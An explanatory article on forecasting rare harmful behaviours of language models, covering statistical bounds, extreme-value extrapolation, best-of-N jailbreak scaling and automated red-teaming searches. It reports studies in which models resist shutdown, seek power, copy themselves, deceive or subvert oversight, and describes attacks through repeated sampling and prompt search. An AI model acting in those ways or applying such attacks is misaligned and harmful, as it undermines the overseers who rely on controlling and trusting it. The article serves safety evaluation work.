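# Predicting rare harmful behaviours of trained models without observing them directly

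## What is being predicted, and why ordinary testing misses it

Predicting rare harmful behaviour means estimating how often a trained AI model will do a specific harmful thing, before anyone has seen it do so. The harmful thing is the *target behaviour*, such as giving a working recipe for a nerve agent or, for a coding agent, deleting a customer's database. A model has a *latent tendency* if it is disposed toward the target behaviour but ordinary testing has not shown it. The statistical tools come from older fields such as structural engineering. Researchers began applying them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, around 2024.

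Ordinary testing runs a model on a set of prompts and checks the answers. Its main problem is scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, puts a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for deployed models. Testing will therefore almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, even though that failure is almost certain to occur on the first day of deployment.

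### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a long vector of numbers at each of its layers, and these vectors are its *activations*. From the last one it computes a score for every token that could come next. That score is the token's *logit*. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

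$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Under *greedy* decoding, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different answer on every run. The exponential in the formula never reaches zero, so even a token whose logit is 16 below the highest has a chance of roughly one in nine million, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens first. A model can therefore refuse a request a thousand times and then comply.

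Training sets the numbers inside the model, its *weights*. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a body of text, and the *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests.

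### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure probability per use is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on $p$ is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product with 10 million uses a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

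The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but passing the test is weak evidence of that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses still has a 37% chance of passing, though it would fail about 1,000 times a day at 10 million uses a day. A model that fails once in 10 million uses passes 99.9% of the time, and once deployed has about a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the tester needs 30 million runs without a failure.

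Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of clinical trials, adds the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were, which also applies to AI testing. There, the detector is often another model acting as judge, and the 3/n bound holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

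Testers also worry about failures that nobody thought to name. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen so far. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator of 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run produces a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

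Li and colleagues add a confidence bound that holds whenever the tester stops. A developer tends to look at the results after each batch and stop once they look good. Each look is another chance to see a good result by luck, so an ordinary confidence bound is no longer valid. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was also tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. But by the arithmetic above, no valid 95% bound can be much below $3/n$ after $n$ runs with no failures.

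### What it costs to measure a small probability

Measuring a probability costs more than bounding it. The obvious method is *direct sampling*: run the model on random prompts and count the failures. The standard error of the resulting estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a tester who wants a standard error of a fraction $r$ of the true value needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

runs. For a probability of one in ten million and an error of 10%, that comes to a billion. The number is easy to check by hand: a billion runs should produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically wobbles by its square root, which is 10. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work through the milder case of one failure in 100,000 and get 10 million runs. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes tests that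 replay past conversations through a new model, the company puts the floor of its method at about one in 200,000 messages.

Researchers can measure the probabilities of very rare outputs by direct sampling only in very small models. To get true values to compare estimates against, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per input distribution through language models of one, two and four layers. They studied outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. An output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in such a run, so the "true" values at the bottom of the range are imprecise. Each method being tested was limited to 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, which cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$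 from one of $10^{-20}$.

### Three meanings of "rare"

A single failure rate can hide quite different situations. Jones and colleagues give each prompt $x$ its own *elicitation probability* $p(x)$, the chance that this one prompt, sampled once, produces the target behaviour. The overall probability is the average of $p(x)$ over the *input distribution* $D$, the stated population of prompts:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

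A failure probability $P$ of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails one time in a million. A test that runs each of 10,000 random prompts once can't tell these cases apart. In the first case, someone who wants to misuse the model can get the behaviour on every request once they learn a failing prompt, whereas in the second no choice of prompt helps and they have to keep asking.

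Kim and colleagues found failures concentrated in a small share of prompts. They varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, with roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. To filter out one-off slips, they counted a version as failed only if the majority of repeated answers was wrong or the vote was tied. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 (it is 24). Arithmetic errors are not harmful behaviour, and failures to refuse may not cluster in the same way. If they do, a tester can search over prompts for the cluster, or fit a distribution to the activations on ordinary prompts and extrapolate to untried ones.

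Random sampling produces rare failures even when the prompt never changes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get round safety training). With one greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama on the greedy test, but its figure was ten percentage points lower with repeated sampling. Testing one answer per prompt can therefore hide differences between models as well as the risk itself.

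Judge errors can inflate the share of requests that yield at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, flag about 63% of requests. But Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, reached only 17.9%, so if the judge's false alarms fell evenly across requests, their rate on that model's answers was at most about 2 in 100,000. Some of Llama's 74% could still be judge error, but probably not most of it. To estimate how often such rare harmful answers occur, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately worse version of the model and correct for the difference. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from measured elicitation probabilities, and their forecasts cover mixtures of rare prompts and rare outputs.

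A behaviour can also be rare in the sense that the model does not show it now, on any prompt that anyone is likely to send, but may show it after a small change in its training. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed dataset produces broad harmful behaviour. $P$ is of little help here because it may be effectively zero for the present weights, yet a developer who plans more fine-tuning, or who publishes the weights for others to fine-tune, still has reason to care. That developer needs to know the rate at which the behaviour changes as the training data changes slightly. Sampling from the present model does not measure this rate, however many samples are drawn. Researchers can measure it by changing the data and retraining, or estimate it from the present model using susceptibilities and influence functions.

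### A tendency, on a stated population of prompts

These are all questions about tendency, but much safety testing measures capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity (here, a tendency) as how the model tends to behave. For example, a model may be able to tell someone how to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so.

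Capability and tendency require different evidence. One success shows that a model can do something, but no finite number of refusals proves that it has no tendency to do it. Someone testing for a capability can also use the best prompts available to elicit it. Doing so invalidates a measurement of tendency, because it replaces the prompts the model will receive in use with the tester's own.

That matters because the probability belongs to the model and the prompts together. Wu and Hilton build this into their definition of the problem, which is to estimate

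$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ and $C$ is a yes-or-no check for the target behaviour. Take away $D$ and the expression has no value. Suppose a certain odd phrase always triggers the behaviour and occurs in one request in 10 million. If someone posts the phrase on a forum and it then occurs in one request in 10,000, the failure rate has risen a thousandfold with no change to the model at all.

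In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive outputs, using random prompts assembled from a second model's vocabulary. When the researchers swapped the second model, and so changed the prompts, the estimates changed substantially. They present their figures as a common basis for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

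Test inputs can differ from what a model receives in use by much more than vocabulary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two ways of finding out whether a model would copy itself to avoid replacement. One is a short question that describes the situation and asks for a yes or no. The other gives the model what an agent in that position would receive, such as office chat about lunch, an email announcing a version upgrade, and a listing of files. They say the evidence that answers to the question fail to predict the agent's behaviour is preliminary and the matter is unresolved. Even so, applying a rate measured on such questions to the agent requires a separate argument.

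### Search, and measures of susceptibility

Most of the methods search for an example of the target behaviour. The most familiar is automated red teaming, which uses software to find prompts that make a model misbehave. Eshra and colleagues point out that it finds severe failures but does not measure how often they occur, because its prompts are not drawn from the population over which that rate is defined. *Importance sampling* recovers the rate by sampling where failures are common and reweighting each sample. If a failing prompt is sampled 1,000 times as often as it appears in the input distribution, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

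This works when the search succeeds. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs, a search over prompts often finds no trigger, and the estimate is zero. That zero is as ambiguous as one from direct sampling, and it takes more compute to get. Wu and Hilton wanted methods that still work when the search is hard, so they tried extrapolating from logits and activations, which requires no failing input. In their experiments, importance sampling still mostly gave better estimates.

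Measuring susceptibility also requires no example of the behaviour. The researcher picks an *observable*, any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a chosen set of texts. The researcher then averages this number over a *posterior over weights*, a probability distribution that favours weights with low training loss. The *susceptibility* is the rate at which this average changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. An *influence function* estimates how the model's output would change if a single training example counted more or less in training.

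A prompt that triggers the behaviour proves that the behaviour exists, and anyone with access to the model can run it again. A susceptibility does not prove this, because it measures how much an observable changes per unit of shift in the data. Using it to estimate the chance of harm requires an argument about which observable represents the behaviour, and experiments to support that argument. However, a susceptibility can be nonzero even when nobody has found a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

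## Extrapolating from measured probabilities to deployment scale

A prompt that a model refuses in every test still has an elicitation probability, and a tester can often measure it. If the target behaviour is one fixed piece of text, a single run of the model gives the probability of each token in the text given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast how likely the riskiest prompt in a large deployment is to produce the behaviour. The test set can be hundreds of times smaller than the deployment and need not contain any failures.

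### The method

The tester draws $m$ prompts from the input distribution, measures $p$ for each, and converts it to a score (logarithms in the formulas are natural):

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.2, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.37. The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so any extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability.

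Next, the tester sorts the scores. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000 of the input distribution, the second highest for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on. Jones and colleagues do not state the exact fraction, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a paper that tests the method and tries to repair it, infer from the plotted points that the $i$-th highest score gets $i/(m+1)$. The tester then fits a straight line by least squares through the ten highest scores:

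$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer.

To forecast for a deployment of $n$ prompts, the tester finds the score $\psi_n$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. At that score $S = 1/n$, so

$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

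Substituting $\psi_n$ into the last formula gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks $-\log p_n$ by the same factor, which is the power law the method relies on.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts reaches $p = 0.0001$ and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.001. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter less, and the line predicts another quarter off at every further tenfold step:

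| Rarity of the prompt | $-\log p$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The fitted line predicts much slower growth than if $p$ kept rising tenfold, as it did between the two measurements, which would take it to 0.1 at 1 in 100,000 and to certainty at 1 in a million. But the line never levels off below 1, so the method cannot show that a model is safe at every scale. It can only estimate how large the deployment must be before some prompt reaches a given probability.

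Jones and colleagues print the solved formula with $\log n - b$, but the derivation gives $\log n + b$. In the example, where $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ about −22.4, the printed version gives 0.99 at 1 in 100,000 instead of 0.02. An error that large would have ruined their results, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the printed equation. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the correct sign.

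### Why the points should lie on a line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a flood to expect once in a century. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution:

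$$\Pr(\text{max} \le x) = e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. For large $x$ the inner exponential is tiny, and since $e^{-\epsilon} \approx 1-\epsilon$ for tiny $\epsilon$, the chance of exceeding $x$ is about $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$. Its logarithm is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. Individual scores inherit the slope. When exceeding $x$ is rare, the highest of $N$ scores is about $N$ times as likely to do it as a single score, which moves the line up by $\log N$ without tilting it.

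The theorem does not determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more prompts and keeping the best one is a crude kind of optimisation, so they expect $\log(-\log p)$ of the best prompt to also fall linearly with $\log n$. The analogy is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

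A Gumbel maximum also doesn't guarantee that the logarithm of $S$ follows a straight line over the range needed for the forecast. Normally distributed scores have Gumbel maxima too, but the logarithm of their $S$ bends downward as the score rises. A line fitted to the ten highest scores is therefore accurate near them but overestimates how often much higher scores occur. Forecasting for a deployment 100 times the size of the test requires the tail to stay straight while $S$ falls by another factor of 100.

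### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the same line.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ deployment prompts. Its forecast is $p_n$, which is 0.02 for 100,000 prompts in the example.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the tester finds the $n$ at which $p_n$ equals the threshold and takes $1/n$. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a frequency of one in 100 billion.

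*Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts, each sampled once, produces the target behaviour:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

They forecast it by simulating a deployment with $n$ randomly drawn elicitation probabilities. Most draws come from the measured values, and draws rarer than 1 in $m$ come from the fitted line.

The measures can differ widely for the same model. In the example, the top 1% of prompts alone contribute about 5 in a million to the average failure probability. Over 100,000 prompts, this gives a 42% chance of at least one failure, although the worst single prompt fails only about 2% of the time. Nearly half of the contribution comes from prompts between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, a range that a test of 1,000 prompts covers directly. Aggregate risk therefore depends less on the extrapolation than worst-query risk does in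 this example.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned instructions for making or handling 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each forecast, they fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

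In most of these tests, the target behaviour was one specific sentence, or one keyword in that sentence given the words before it. The probability of either takes little compute to measure exactly, but neither covers the many other ways of giving the same information. The keyword version also assumes the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and used it to predict the extremes. They call this the log-normal method, because $-\log p$ then has a log-normal distribution. The comparison tests whether the ten highest scores predict the extremes better than the whole set does. It doesn't test the Gumbel against a rival shape, because the maxima of a normal distribution also approach a Gumbel. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

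| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were decent, but a developer with a single forecast would not know whether it was one of the very bad ones. When forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth.

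The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%.

Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the Gumbel-tail error by 0.68 but the log-normal error by only 0.08. This makes sense, because the ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the distribution, which is too large a share to represent the tail well.

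The log-normal method did especially badly on behaviour frequency because small errors in the score become large errors in rarity. With the slope in the worked example, an error of 0.29 in the score changes the estimated rarity tenfold. Some of the forecast error also came from the random choice of test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random test sets, the error halved, but a developer normally has only one test set.

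They also ran a smaller and more realistic version on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a given keyword, rather than computing the probability of a fixed sentence. With up to 10,000 deployment prompts, the error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, against 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt. The error was smaller than with fixed sentences partly because probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred samples leave less room for error. Angell and colleagues, who call the fixed sentences and keywords hand-crafted proxies, later estimated the probability of harmful answers directly and used extreme value theory to predict the worst case on unseen prompts.

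For misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues varied the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer gives a model before users write to it. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and combined them with 107 two-choice questions in which one answer had the model seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on average in plain probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.18, on the cases a developer would care about, in which no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. On averages over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended use.

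Another test used forecasts to choose whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget should have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Forecasts from small samples of both options picked the better one in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

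### Ten points and a bend in the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error for the highest deployment score into parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

$T$ is sampling noise, $C$ comes from the tail's curvature, and $G$ comes from a kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but not in the test.

The noise is substantial because ten points determine the slope only roughly. Even on a perfectly straight tail, a good estimate of how fast scores rise with rarity has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the worked example, with the value at 1 in 1,000 held fixed, an error of that size changes the forecast at 1 in 100,000 to 0.009 or 0.04, depending on its direction, and the forecast at 1 in a billion to 0.11 or 0.50.

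$T$ is also biased toward forecasts that are too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but that score is sometimes much rarer, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,780. The tenth highest, which the method treats as 1 in 100, averages 1 in 105. The fit therefore underestimates how much rarer scores become as they rise, which makes the forecast too high. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose red-teaming forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

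An earlier version of the analysis, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as favourable to safety. The later paper warns against relying on it as a safety margin, because the size of the overshoot depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A different formula for the rank fractions can remove the bias but not the noise.

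$C$ can have either sign. The forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly with rarity, as normally distributed scores do, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

### Failures of a kind the test set lacks

$G$ is the most worrying term because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 50,000 uses an odd encoding on which the refusal training has no effect, and the model complies with such prompts half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of containing at least one of them, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The forecast compliance probability for the worst deployment prompt is 0.02, but the actual probability is usually 0.5. The ten highest test scores don't reveal this error, because they all come from prompts that fail for a different reason.

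In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the problem with extrapolation, because in summer many lakes have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer do not show the drop.

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for the problem in real data. They took user messages that a classifier had marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion weights, and the forecast was too low for all of them. Jones and colleagues mostly found the opposite. One plausible explanation is that a single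 template produced nearly all the prompts for each substance in their main experiment, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts, some of them rare.

A related assumption is that test and deployment prompts come from the same input distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small beta release, and acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such mismatch in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in the extreme tail, given a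 large enough deployment. Overall similarity between test and deployment prompts is therefore weak evidence that they match in the tail, which the forecast depends on.

Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of prompts, where direct checks are impossible, with only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. Their results offer some support, since forecasts from 1,000 prompts were no worse at 90,000 than at 10,000. But going from 1,000 to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and their longest experiment covered about three. Rarer kinds of prompt can also appear with each further step. Their better proposal is to keep measuring after release, because a developer who refits the line on live traffic extrapolates less far and uses the prompts people actually send.

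### Changing the model so that the forecast works

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster can accurately predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make it easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and use the squared error as the loss.

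A model can become more predictable by becoming more harmful. In one run of the password game without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies a prompt's gradient only if following it would lower that prompt's risk. With this rule, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the leak probability also fell. Training the model directly to lower its risk cut the forecast error by less than a factor of 6. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a variant that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

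The approach needs measurements at deployment scale on the training prompts, which forecasting was supposed to avoid, so it is useful mainly when a developer has to make many forecasts from small test sets. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights. A model trained against a risk score can also learn to lower its score while still misbehaving, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the 4-billion-weight model with about 8,000 sampled replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the fine-tuned model in none.

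### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. For any single request, the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$.

Researchers had found, however, that the failure rate averaged over many requests declines much more slowly, as a power law in $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After $k$ attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If the density of $p$ across requests behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the share of such requests is proportional to $k^{-b}$, so the average follows a power law with exponent $b$. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions. This explains why the average failure rate for Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power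 law. Every one of the 159 harmful requests had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of requests with very low $p$ to slow the decline.

Forecasts of success after many attempts depend on the requests with the lowest $p$, whereas the Gumbel-tail method forecasts worst-query risk, which depends on the prompts with the highest $p$.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting formula. They model $p$ across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how many requests have $p$ near zero. If a share $A_n$ of requests has succeeded after $n$ attempts each, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

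$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and 60% of requests broken after 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 84% will be broken after 1,000. In experiments, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a naive baseline. The experiments also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text was weaker than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

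A more obvious approach is to plot success against attempts on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. Least squares assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but they all come from the same samples, and some are much noisier than others. The share of requests that have not succeeded after $k$ attempts may also be a sum of two power laws, with the slower-decaying one too small to notice until $k$ is large. The first two objections apply equally to the ten sorted scores in the Gumbel-tail fit, and the third resembles the problem of a test set that lacks some kind of prompt. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts of successes and failures, and use most of their samples on the requests that are least likely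 to succeed.

All these formulas for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who read the refusal and adjust their next prompt.

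## Searching over prompts, and turning a search into a probability

An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt is running a search, and developers automate the same kind of search to test their own models. Typically, one model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The prompt-writing model uses the scores to base its next round on the prompts that came closest to producing the target behaviour. This can uncover a failure that direct sampling would need millions of runs to find, but it does not measure the failure's probability.

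### What automated searches have found

Some researchers train a model, called an investigator, to search for prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, first train the investigator to take an answer and write a prompt that could have produced it. They then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the investigator more when its prompts make the target behaviour more likely.

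When the behaviour is rare, nearly every prompt earns the same reward of zero, and the investigator learns almost nothing. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes this problem and her lab's remedy in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a recorded talk. A second model, the proposal model, supplies sample answers, and a formula turns these into a smoother reward. Suppose the proposal model writes only answers that show the behaviour. Let $g(y \mid x)$ be the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model under test does. A lower bound on the elicitation probability is then

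$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The bound holds because the average of $\pi/g$ over these answers cannot exceed $p(x)$, and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. If the model under test is a millionth as likely as the proposal model to write each answer, the elicitation probability is at least one in a million. A slightly better prompt might raise this lower bound to one in 100,000. The investigator then gets a higher reward, although a thousand sampled answers to either prompt would probably contain no example of the behaviour.

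Transluce calls this the propensity bound and used it in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, the investigators wrote realistic prompts in ordinary language for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They got models to encourage self-harm, among other behaviours. The bound applies to the prompts the investigator wrote and doesn't account for how often users write similar ones.

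A single odd prompt that makes a model misbehave may never come up in use. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over descriptions of prompts, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One model writes the descriptions and another writes varied, realistic queries that fit them. A reward model scores how badly each answer violates a stated principle, for example that the assistant should not be sexist. A filter penalises queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, since violations in reply to those are unsurprising.

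One search procedure trains the description-writing model by reinforcement learning. Another keeps a pool of the queries that drew the worst answers, uses a strong model to identify what those queries have in common, and tests new queries from that category and from random ones. Across seven models and 12 principles, both procedures found categories that drew worse answers than those found by a random search with the same number of queries, and the pool procedure tended to find them sooner.

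Some of the categories would have been hard to guess. One model was far more likely to write about AI supremacy when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A request for funny names of academic courses for women produced plainly sexist suggestions. Rahn and colleagues rank categories by average violation score, which measures how bad the answers in a category are, but not how many count as failures or how much real traffic falls into the category.

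Other tools start from a person's description of what to look for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses AI agents as auditors, which worked from 111 written instructions and elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse across 14 frontier models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 behavioural patterns that automated methods elicited from frontier models. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the researcher names a behaviour, and the software generates scenarios, runs the model in them and reports how often and how severely the behaviour appears. Its first release included results for four behaviours on 16 models.

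### Why a search gives neither a rate nor a bound

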